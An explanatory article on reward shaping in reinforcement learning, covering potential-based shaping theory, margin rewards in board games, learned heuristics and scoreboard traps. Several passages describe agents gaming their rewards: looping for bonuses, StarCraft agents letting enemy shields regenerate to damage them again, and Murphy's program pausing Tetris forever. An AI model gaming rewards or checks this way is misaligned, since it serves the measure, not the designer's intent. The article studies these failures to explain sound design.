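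Discounting limits the return from a loop, but the limit can be high. If one lap takes L steps and collects a total reward of R, endless laps return at most R / (1 − γᴸ). On Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions per lap, because the agent has to turn round, and earns up to 0.118. With γ = 0.99, endless laps return up to about 2.0, roughly what the agent would get for going to the goal.

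They trained 20 agents with this increase-only bonus, ten on the grid with the wall and ten on one with a strip of lava in place of the wall. None learned to reach the goal, and nearly all their test episodes contained loops. On the wall task, the same learner with no bonus reached the goal in practically every final test, and agents that received the discounted change in the same straight-line distance succeeded in 97 percent. The failure on this task therefore came from leaving out the deductions, not from the distance measure.

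The StarCraft agents that Dharna and colleagues describe, which let enemy shields recover in order to damage them again, had a reward with the same gap. The agents' benchmark, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), consists of small battles, and its stated goal is the win rate. By default, however, agents earn reward for dealing damage and killing units, with a bonus for winning. A designer can think of the enemy's remaining strength as a negative heuristic. Agents earn reward when that strength falls but lose none when the shields recover. The reappearing targets in CoastRunners leave a similar gap.

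*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently reports the exploit and shows when it appeared during training. In one battle, the agents control three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are stronger at close quarters. A good tactic is to shoot, retreat when the Zealots come near and shoot again. After a little training, the agents won almost every battle. Later, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. This order makes sense, because agents must be good at surviving before they can keep their enemies alive, and shooting and retreating also gives the Zealots' shields time to recover.

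The designers took the risk because, according to the same 2021 paper, learning from the result alone is prohibitively hard in most of the battles. The benchmark also offers that option, with a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

### Rewarding the final margin

A designer can also change only the reward the agent receives at the end of the game. In many games this means rewarding the winning margin, so that a win by 20 earns more than a win by 1.

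Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, studied such rewards in nine board games with no chance and no hidden information. The programs learned by playing against themselves, using a search to choose their moves. The usual reward, b, is 1 if the first player wins, −1 if the second player wins and 0 for a draw. Cohen-Solal replaces it with what the paper calls a reinforcement heuristic, a function h_r that satisfies one condition for any two finished games s and s′:

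if b(s) < b(s′), then h_r(s) < h_r(s′)

Every win must be worth more than every draw, and every draw more than every loss, but the designer can rank wins freely against each other. One heuristic counts pieces and gives the first player max(n₁ − n₂, 1) for a win, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pieces the first and second players have left. The minimum of 1 is needed because a player can win with fewer pieces than the opponent, and using the difference alone would score that win as a loss.

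In a game without chance, the condition is enough to preserve perfect play. If a player can force a win, some strategy wins whatever the opponent does, and each of those wins is worth more than any draw or loss. The strategy with the highest guaranteed value must guarantee at least as much, so it also wins.

Cohen-Solal trained each version for 48 hours, repeated the training 48 times and had the resulting programs play one another. Not every heuristic makes sense in every game, so the last column of the table gives the average result for the plain win-or-loss reward over the same games as the heuristic beside it.

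| Value of a finished game depends on | Games | Matches won | Won with plain win or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 3 | 69.1% | 40.0% |
| Number of moves, additive version | 9 | 54.9% | 40.3% |
| Number of moves, multiplicative version | 9 | 50.4% | 40.3% |
| Pieces left | 2 | 46.3% | 45.0% |
| Choice of moves during the game | 7 | 45.4% | 42.3% |

The two versions based on the number of moves favour quick wins and slow defeats. They need no knowledge of the game, and the additive one did better than plain win or loss in all nine games, though only barely in Othello. The final score did best in every game that had one. Cohen-Solal attributes this to the program learning how far ahead a player is as well as who is likely to win.

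Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee better learning. Rewarding an agent for having more moves to choose from than its opponent helped in six games, but in Othello, agents trained this way won only 18.5 percent of matches, compared with 49.8 percent for agents trained on the game result alone.

The argument about forced wins also assumes exact values, but a learning program has only estimates for most positions. If its search has proved that one move wins by 2, and another move has an unproven estimate of 10, choosing the larger number gives up a guaranteed win. Cohen-Solal corrects this by comparing proven results first and using the estimated value only to break ties. All the programs in the table had this correction.

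Chance breaks the guarantee altogether. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe plan and a risky one:

- **Safe:** a 0.9 chance of winning by 1 and a 0.1 chance of losing by 1. The expected margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- **Risky:** a 0.5 chance of winning by 20 and a 0.5 chance of losing by 1. The expected margin is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

The margin ranks every win above every loss, as the condition requires, but an agent that maximises the expected margin chooses the risky plan, which wins half its games, over the safe plan, which wins nine in ten. If the reward is instead 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the safe plan has an expected reward of 0.8 and the risky plan 0, so the agent chooses the safe plan. Ranking the outcomes correctly is not enough here because the agent maximises an average, which also depends on the sizes of the rewards.

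A small bonus for the margin does less harm. If the reward is 1 + w × margin for a win and −(1 + w × margin) for a loss, the safe plan has an expected reward of 0.8 + 0.8w and the risky one 9.5w. The agent therefore chooses the safe plan when w is below about 0.09. This threshold is specific to the example, and a game with larger possible margins would need a smaller w.

Cohen-Solal expects most of the paper's techniques to carry over to a wider class of problems, but a designer can't reuse the order-preserving condition unchanged. The problem also arises in games without dice. In chess, the outcome of a position depends on chance if the opponent sometimes blunders or the agent explores by making random moves.

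### Murphy's Nintendo player

A heuristic can also go wrong when nobody writes it by hand. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, built a program that derives a measure of progress from a recording of a person playing. The paper appeared at a joke conference, but the program is real. It tries button presses in a Nintendo emulator and keeps those that lead to states its heuristic rates highly. This is search rather than reinforcement learning, so the program trains no policy.

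The console has 2,048 bytes of general memory, and games usually store facts such as the score or the number of lives at fixed addresses. Murphy assumes that winning means some of these numbers go up. A single byte is often not enough to track progress. In Super Mario Bros., the level number rises from 1 to 4 within a world and then returns to 1 when the next world begins. The pair (world, level) does keep rising in lexicographic order, which compares worlds first and levels only when the worlds are equal, the same way alphabetical order compares the letters of words.

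To find such orderings, the program starts with an empty list and adds memory locations one at a time until no more qualify. A location qualifies only if, among the successive moments that the list so far rates as equal, its byte never falls and rises at least once. The program picks at random among the qualifying locations, so it can produce many different orderings. It makes 50 from the whole recording. It makes others from shorter stretches or from widely spaced moments, because a value such as Mario's position goes down briefly whenever he has to step back.

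The program then gives each ordering a weight. It sorts the values the ordering took during the recording and converts the value at each moment to a fraction between 0 and 1, according to its place in the sorted list. The weight is the sum of the changes in this fraction from one moment to the next. This is another telescoping sum, this time without discounting, so the weight equals the final fraction minus the first. The program discards orderings with a negative weight.

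Murphy's original code made a mistake in this sum by treating the fraction before the first moment as 0, so it never subtracted the starting value. An ordering that began at 0.9 and sank to 0.8 should have received no weight, but the code gave it 0.8. Murphy had spent about six weekends improving the search, largely because of one spot in the second level where Mario jumped onto a ledge for some coins and stayed in the dead end until time ran out. With the weights corrected, Mario took the coins, jumped back down and finished the level.

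The program keeps 40 possible sequences of future button presses, each about 1 to 13 seconds long and made mostly from short pieces of the human's input. It plays them out, commits to the button presses for the next sixth of a second that give the best prospects, and repeats. Sixteen seconds of play take about an hour to compute.

With settings that Murphy had tuned only on Super Mario Bros., the results on other games varied widely:

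- **Super Mario Bros.:** The program reliably finished the first two levels and exploited a bug that lets Mario stomp on an enemy above him. In the third level it jumped into a pit. Murphy's explanation is that the orderings ignored lives and that dying set Mario back only one screen.
- **Adventure Island:** It completed several levels of this running and jumping game.
- **Pac-Man:** It dodged the ghosts skilfully, but died on the first level with 13 dots left, once none of its futures reached a dot.
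- **Karate Kid:** It lost in the last round of the opening tournament. A fighter wins by reducing the opponent's health, and the orderings register only numbers that rise.
- **Bubble Bobble:** It reached the fifth level, although the human recording stopped at the beginning of the fourth.

In Bubble Bobble, the program also learned to pause the game. On its last life, when the situation looked bad, it paused for about a thousand frames and generated new futures until it found a good one, which it then carried out. It could pause because Murphy had pressed Start to get through the opening menu. Murphy suspects that a paused game still looked like modest progress because some bytes, such as the current position in the music, keep rising.

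The program did worst at Tetris. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked the pieces quickly instead of fitting them together, and it never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Murphy doesn't trace the cause, but the orderings learned for Tetris seem to include frame counters, which rise steadily whatever the player does. If those counters keep rising during a pause, the heuristic rates an endless pause above a finished game.

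## Can a heuristic be added to the score without changing which policy is best?

A heuristic can be added without changing which policy is best if the agent receives the discounted change in the heuristic on top of its original reward. The terms of that change cancel over a game, so they add the same amount to the return of every policy that finishes and don't affect how those policies compare. Researchers call a heuristic used in this way a *potential* and write it Φ. Adding a potential also preserves any flaws in the original reward. If a game score rewards circling more than finishing, as the one in CoastRunners seems to have done, the combined reward does too.

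### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. In each state s the agent takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The designer replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is then best under R′ exactly when it is best under R. The potential can be any function of the state, however inaccurate as a heuristic, but a few conditions apply. The γ in the formula must be the agent's discount factor. If the task can go on forever, the potential must be bounded. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward, and the potential there must be zero.

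The proof, as Klassen sets it out, uses *action values*. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

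Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it is the same for every a′. The first three terms in the brackets are now the new reward R′, so the quantity Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the modified task. That equation has only one solution, so the optimal action values under R′ are

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any state, the change lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. It lowers the action values of any other policy by that amount too, so a policy that is nearly optimal under R′ is equally close to optimal under R.

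### A grid with a misleading heuristic

As an example, suppose an agent moves on a grid with two rows. The top row holds square A, square B and the goal, and the bottom row holds squares C, D and E. A wall separates B from the goal, so an agent on B has to go through D and E to reach it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. A move into a wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it is.

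The designer forgets about the wall and sets Φ to 3 minus the number of squares to the goal. That gives B and E a potential of 2, A and D a potential of 1, and C a potential of 0. The goal also gets 0, because the episode ends there. An agent on B then has these choices:

| Move from B | Original action value | Added reward for the move | New action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to D | 0.810 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −1.190 |
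| Right, into the wall | 0.729 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −1.271 |
| Left to A | 0.656 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −1.344 |

An agent that considered only the next reward would push against the wall, because that move has the smallest penalty. Over the whole episode, going down is still best, and by the same margin as before. The last step, from E to the goal, gives 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, but that is better than staying on E, which gives −0.2 per move and a discounted total of −2 if the agent never leaves.

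With a perfect heuristic, the agent could choose the best move by looking only at the next reward. If Φ equals the best achievable return from each square, the move down gives an added reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the other two give −0.081 and −0.154. Ng and colleagues therefore suggested using an estimate of the best achievable return as the potential. In one of their experiments, the agent lost 1 point per step on a grid where a move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their estimate was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

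### What the converse rules out

The theorem also has a converse, which is easy to overstate. Ng and colleagues write that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe.) *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, explains that for any added reward that is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some original reward for which the addition changes which policy is best. The game at hand may not be one of these cases.

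Suppose that reaching the door in the five-square corridor gives 1, γ is 0.9, there is no move limit, and the designer adds a bonus that is not potential-based: every step to the right earns it, and steps to the left deduct nothing. If the bonus is 0.1, an agent on square 4 gets 1.1 for going through the door and 0.47 for pacing back and forth forever, so walking to the door remains best. If the bonus is 0.5, the door gives 1.5 and pacing gives 2.37. The designer has to know the corridor to establish that the smaller bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a potential-based bonus does so without that knowledge. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

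### Endings, and heuristics that change during training

The added term can change which policy is best if final positions have nonzero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent starts from a state with potential 0 and chooses between two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the added term, the first gives 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the first, which has the lower reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

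An earlier proposal was to add nothing on the last move. Grześ points out that this only moves the problem back a step, since the positions just before the two endings can have potentials that are just as unequal. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem, because the last move then cancels everything the agent gained from rising potentials along the way. Grześ also applies this rule to episodes cut off by a time limit, so a position that comes last in such an episode has zero potential there but keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that continue through it.

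Designers also often want to improve a heuristic while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, noted that the existing proofs assumed a fixed potential, and extended the guarantee to potentials that change. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the added reward is

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The reward therefore uses the potential each position had when the agent was there. Suppose a square has a potential of 3 when the agent arrives, and the designer raises it to 5 after the agent leaves. The deduction for leaving must still be 3. If the program uses the new value instead, the agent loses 2 points it never received.

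Many modern algorithms make this hard to respect because they store old moves in a *replay buffer* and learn from them again later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the 2012 theorem does not by itself cover rewards recomputed later, or potentials that depend on the learner's own internal state, such as its current value estimates. Updating only one of the two terms breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both with the current potential keeps them matched, but this differs from the construction Devlin and Kudenko analysed.

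Both results also hold in games with several learning agents. The added reward preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Grześ shows that the rule about endings is also necessary in these games.

### The heuristic as a first guess

Adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that keep a table of estimated action values. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the added reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the original reward. If both have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

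On the grid, suppose the learner with the added reward starts with all estimates at zero and pushes against the wall from B. It receives −0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.5 its estimate for that move falls from 0 to −0.1. The other learner starts with an estimate of 2 for every move from B. When it makes the same move, it receives nothing and stays on B, so its error is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and its estimate falls from 2 to 1.9. Both learners' estimates for pushing against the wall are now 0.1 below their estimates for the untried moves from B.

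Wiewiora proves by induction that the match holds throughout learning. If the learners also choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all standard methods do, they behave identically.

This explains why a bad potential can't change which policy is best. The heuristic acts as an initial estimate of the return, and experience corrects it. Sutton and Barto likewise recommend putting the designer's knowledge into the initial value function. For a learner that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora suggests setting the starting values and leaving the reward alone. A neural network has no such table, so adding the heuristic to the reward is often more convenient, but the exact equivalence isn't guaranteed.

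A poor first guess can still slow learning. After trying each move from B once, the learner on the grid rates going down at −0.55 and moving into the wall at −0.1, so it will move into the wall repeatedly before it learns not to. Wiewiora warns that when starting values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal at all.

### The best policy and the policy that training reaches

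The theorem concerns which policy is best, and training may stop far short of that policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. Φ was the ideal potential, exactly the best achievable return from each square. The agent quickly learned the route when all action values started at 0, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

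This happens because the agent compares actions it has tried with ones it hasn't. Under this potential, the best move from any square has a value of 0 and every other move has a value below 0. If all estimates start at −1, almost any move turns out better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried early on. If they start at 1, every move turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try all of them, often several times.

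Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant, b / (γ − 1), to the potential Φ everywhere except at the end of an episode, which changes the reward for every ordinary move by b. The right b is (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the usual reward per step. In a second set of grid experiments, where every non-goal move gave 0, the agent learned the route within 250,000 steps only when b matched this formula.

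The same correction can cause problems when episodes end. When each step subtracted 1 point, the matching constant made the potentials strongly negative, so the agent received a large positive reward whenever an episode ended, even if the time limit cut it off. In some runs the agent learned quickly, but in others it kept returning to a position where an earlier episode had happened to run out of time.

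A smaller problem is that, with discounting, a slight improvement can earn a negative reward when Φ is positive. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 0.9 to 0.905 gives 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9, or about −0.004. The total over the episode is unaffected.

### A navigation test with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects in a grid study and registered its main comparisons in advance. In one task, the agent has to find the only gap in a wall. In the other, the gap is in a strip of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it.

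They compared three rewards: a reward only for reaching the goal, that reward plus a potential based on straight-line distance, and that reward plus a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles. Each combination had ten runs of three million steps. Each table cell shows the success rate averaged over training, followed by the rate at the end.

| Task and view | No heuristic | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
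|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 56% / 76% | 45% / 61% | 84% / 93% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 44% / 71% | 45% / 71% | 79% / 89% |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 89% / 100% | 90% / 97% | 88% / 98% |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 94% / 96% | 82% / 93% | 65% / 68% |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task because the agent's difficulty there was finding the gap. Without a heuristic, the agent had not crossed the lava line in 88 percent of the episodes that ran out of time at the end of training. The straight-line potential, which points towards the goal whether or not there is a gap, made no clear difference. The evidence that the shortest-path potential works better than no heuristic is strong with the smaller view (p = 0.007) and borderline with the larger one (p = 0.0499).

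In the wall task, the agent already did well without a heuristic, so adding one could not help much. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential clearly slowed learning. The low average for the shortest-path potential comes mostly from the three runs that got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that an agent with a small view may struggle to learn values that include a term for its position on a map it can't see, but they didn't test this.

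Both potentials also led to more deaths early on. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5 percent of episodes ended in lava without a heuristic, 28.9 percent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 percent with the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 percent.

This happened because the potential had to be 0 wherever an episode ended, including in the lava. It was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 near the goal. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore gave about +0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal gave about +0.12. Over a full episode, dying and reaching the goal yield the same discounted total from the potential, but only reaching the goal adds the task reward. Lava is therefore never the best choice, but an agent at the start of training has not yet learned this, so policy invariance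 does not protect against dangerous behaviour during learning.

Lowering the straight-line potential on squares beside the lava didn't reduce early deaths, which stayed at 56.3 percent. This is unsurprising, since a lower potential next to the lava makes the step into it more rewarding. The change also penalises the gap, which lies in the same row.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar thought a heuristic might help more when the agent sees less, but they found no detectable difference between the two views on their registered measure, the number of steps from the barrier to the goal. The study covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm with fixed settings. The program computed the potentials from the full map, so part of the benefit may come from the information in the shortest path, which a designer could have given the agent in another way.

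### Potentials from language and vision models

Adding Motif's reward, which is learned from a language model's preferences, is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Several 2026 papers try to get this guarantee by using a model's judgement as a potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) has a language model split a task into subgoals and rate from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one, then uses these ratings as the potential. In a numerical check on a task with three states, the best policy stayed the same under four potentials, including one with values up to 20 times the size of the reward.

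Their guarantee has a gap, however. With g for the current subgoal, the added reward is

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Suppose the agent completes a subgoal by picking up a key, and its score for that subgoal is 1. In the same position, its score for the next subgoal, opening a door, is 0. The agent has gained γ × 1 for arriving, but the next step deducts 0 instead of 1, so the terms no longer cancel and the agent keeps the extra reward. If the system revises its plan often, this could happen repeatedly. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation. The three-state check couldn't reveal the problem because it had no subgoals.

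Hounwanou and colleagues also haven't shown that the scores speed up learning. They turned the potential off in their training test because scoring every step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. The agent with the language model's plan succeeded in 9.3 percent of episodes and a standard agent in 28.1 percent. Each agent had only three runs, and the error ranges were wide and overlapped. The agent with the plan never got past its first subgoal, because the planner's wording never matched the phrases the program used to recognise a completed subgoal.

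Müller and Kudenko (2026) provide better evidence in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They showed a vision-language model pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and asked which image was closer to a goal described in words. They used the answers to train a network to score images, much as Motif does with messages. They then mapped the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and used it as the potential, so that the reward of 1 for success would always outweigh the deduction at the end.

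They tested this on seven tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or turning on a light, and in all of them the agent learned at least somewhat faster than with the success reward alone. They also tried adding the learned score itself to the reward, instead of differences in the score. That did about as well in two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. The comparison is a fairly direct test of the potential-based form because both versions learned from the same kind of judgement, although each set-up had only five runs.

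The models' judgements were poor. The two models had 16 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and their accuracy ranged from 48 to 75 percent. Always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5 percent. In four tasks the model chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time, regardless of which image came second. For opening a drawer and opening a door, it did no better than chance. The agent still did slightly better than with no heuristic, whereas adding the score directly made it worse.

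Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy in the door task and ran each setting 20 times. Clear gains began at 60 percent accuracy. When every label was wrong, the agent started more slowly but still learned the task and ended up ahead of the agent without a heuristic. Müller and Kudenko suspect that the wrong potential still made it explore more. The 2012 theorem doesn't strictly cover their system, because it recomputes the stored rewards whenever the potential changes, but the results are as robust as the theory would suggest.

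Other 2026 papers apply the idea to training language-model agents, with weaker guarantees. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state, and uses the differences to assign credit to the steps of a long task. *TACO* (2026) applies a potential difference to tool use. It uses the theorem to justify the form of its signal but claims no full guarantee, because it rescales the signal across whole attempts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards that a language model writes as code, and states that they lack this guarantee. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

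### Giving up invariance for a shorter horizon

A potential leaves the agent with as long a task as before. Even when Φ is so good that looking one move ahead would be enough, the learning algorithm still tries to estimate returns over the whole episode. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, change the discount factor as well as the reward. The agent trains on

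r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)], with discount factor γ̃ = λγ

The mixing parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the heuristic has no effect and the agent learns the original task. At λ = 0 the agent's discount factor is zero, so it judges each move only by the immediate reward plus the heuristic value of the next state, discounted by γ. In between, the heuristic partly replaces the later rewards, which the lower discount factor shrinks. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.2 percent of its full value, compared with 37 percent at λ = 1. Cheng and colleagues' method normally raises λ towards 1 during training, so the heuristic influences the agent early on and then gradually stops.

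The best policy can now change. Suppose h has the same values that Φ had on the grid with the forgotten wall. With λ = 0.5, an agent on B gets a return of 1.64 for pushing against the wall forever and at most 1.19 for moving down, so it stays. With λ = 0.95, it gets 0.85 for going round to the goal and 0.62 for staying, so it goes to the goal. If the same heuristic were used as a potential, it would only slow the agent down.

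Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. The *regret* comes from solving the modified task imperfectly, and a shorter horizon makes it easier to reduce. The *bias* comes from solving the wrong task. If h is within ε of the best achievable return in every state, apart from a constant, then

bias ≤ ((1 − λγ) / (1 − γ))² × ε

For γ = 0.99, the bound is about 35ε at λ = 0.95, 2,550ε at λ = 0.5 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so at λ = 0 the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01. The bound is also loose at λ = 1, where it gives ε although the true bias is zero.

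A finer bound has a factor of 1 − λ and depends on only two kinds of error: values that are too low along the best policy's route, and values that are too high where the agent goes. The second kind can't add to the bias if the heuristic is what Cheng and colleagues call *improvable*, meaning that in every state, some action has an immediate reward plus discounted next heuristic value of at least h(s). Cautious estimates meet this condition more easily. The grid heuristic fails it on B, where h is 2 and the best move gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

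In a chain of ten states, the value function of a policy that moved at random made a better heuristic than that of a short-sighted policy, although the random policy earned less from the start. The random policy's values rose and fell in the same places as the true values.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 runs per set-up. In a task where an arm had to reach a target and received no reward for getting closer, their agent learned much faster than both the standard algorithm and the same algorithm with h as a potential. In four movement tasks with dense rewards, they learned h from earlier training data. Their agent again learned faster overall, though the gain was small in one task and it may have settled on a worse policy in another. Adding h as a potential did worse than the standard algorithm in these tasks. They think this is partly because the potential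 changed the scale of the rewards, and the algorithm is sensitive to that scale.

The comparison somewhat favours their method because they tuned the λ schedule separately for each task. In one movement task, a hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ at about 0.95 throughout, so the agent never returned to the original task. Values above 0.98 lowered performance.

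## How often does a position that looks better lead to a worse result?

In the eight strategy games that Liu and colleagues measured, the position with the higher current score led to the worse result in 8 to 68 percent of the pairs they compared. Their main experiments use Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization, in which players found cities, research technologies, and negotiate or fight. The game displays a running score based on things like citizens, technologies, wonders and culture. The study uses the player's current score as the heuristic and their score at the end of the game as the true objective.

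Both numbers come from the same formula, so they can differ only because of what happens in the remaining turns. The study therefore tests how well the current position predicts the final score, not whether a high final score is worth pursuing. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) estimates the chance of victory in Civilization V from the state at each turn, but uses the estimate to evaluate players, not to train them.

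### Scoreboard traps in eight games

Let S(s) be the current score in position s, and Y(s) the average final score when play continues from s. Positions a and b form a scoreboard trap if

S(a) > S(b) and Y(a) < Y(b)

In Freeciv, a player who founds new cities can fall behind in score for a while and finish ahead, because under the default rules training settlers removes two citizens from a city, and citizens count towards the score.

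*Deceptive Games* (2018) describes a "greedy trap", a game built so that an agent that pursues immediate reward misses a larger reward later on. Liu and colleagues later looked for the same effect in games that weren't designed to deceive.

They estimated Y by saving a position, letting computer players finish the game from there several times, and averaging the results. They then paired positions from different games at similar stages and kept a pair only if the two averages differed by more than twice their combined standard error. The rates below therefore apply only to pairs in which one position fairly clearly led to a better result. The last three columns give the rate at different points in the game.

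| Game | Heuristic | Trap rate | 10–20% through | 40–50% through | 90–100% through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
| Go (9 × 9) | Lead in area | 39% | 13% | 58% | 15% |
| 2048 | Score | 31% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Freeciv, default rules | Score | 26% | 49% | 29% | 8% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% | 18% | 22% | 4% |
| Chess | Material | 16% | 19% | 12% | 2% |
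| Catan | Public victory points | 14% | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% | 5% | 9% | 6% |

A rate of 50 percent means the score predicts the result no better than a coin toss. In Othello, choosing the position with *fewer* discs would have been right about two times in three. But these rates depend on the players as well as the game. Liu and colleagues used deliberately weak programs in most of the games, and stronger players might keep leads that weak ones lose.

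The score usually becomes more reliable towards the end of a game, but the pattern differs between games. In Freeciv the trap rate starts at 55 percent in the first tenth of the game and falls steadily. In Go it rises until the middle of the game and then falls, and in Catan it hardly changes after the opening.

The evidence on game length is weaker. In 60-turn Freeciv games, the current score had an average correlation of 0.81 with the final score, and 30 percent of pairs were traps. In 80-turn games, the correlation was 0.12 and the trap rate was 54 percent. But there were only ten games of each length, and even the average of eight replays predicted the real final score much less accurately in the 80-turn games (0.58, down from 0.98). The 26 percent trap rate in the table comes from 120-turn games, so the rate doesn't simply rise with length.

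When a pair comes from different games, the leader may have lost just because it had a worse map. To check this, Liu and colleagues compared the agent's own training games that began from the same saved position at the same turn. Between turns 50 and 69, 22 percent of these pairs were traps, against 4 percent of pairs with different starts. After turn 90, the figures were 7 and 1 percent. So traps are more common when only the play differs, which is also the comparison an agent has to learn from. But each position had only one outcome, so bad luck later in the game must account for some of these traps.

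### Labels from replayed games

To train a better heuristic, Liu and colleagues needed many pairs of positions with known answers. Their software, CivHarness, restores a saved Freeciv game and has the game's built-in players finish it eight times with different random seeds. The average final score becomes the position's label. The program for Prismata also used playouts, but it ran them while choosing a move. The Freeciv heuristic doesn't need playouts once it has been trained on the labels.

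Such a label depends on who plays the rest of the game. A position that suits the built-in players may be bad for an agent that plays differently. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch for language models that solve mathematics problems. The method returns to an intermediate step, has the current model finish the solution several times, and averages the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of the value under the current policy for any number of continuations, although fewer continuations make it noisier. The method reached the standard methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Liu and colleagues partly address the mismatch by adding the agent's own games to the data, with one final score for each.

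An outcome label may also measure something other than what the designer wants to know. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models to judge individual steps of a solution, using labels from three sources. On a test of finding the first wrong step, the model trained on replay outcomes scored 40.1 out of 100, one trained on a language model's verdicts about the same solutions scored 46.5, and one trained on a smaller set of human labels scored 56.5. Replay outcomes mislabel a step when the replay reaches the right answer from a wrong step, or the wrong answer from a correct one.

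When Zhang and colleagues instead used the models to pick the best of eight complete solutions, the order reversed. Outcome labels gave 65.9 percent correct, the language model's labels 65.3 and human labels 64.9. The differences are small, and a simple majority vote did slightly better than all three. Still, outcome labels seem better suited to judging where a position leads than whether a step was sound, and in Freeciv only where the position leads matters.

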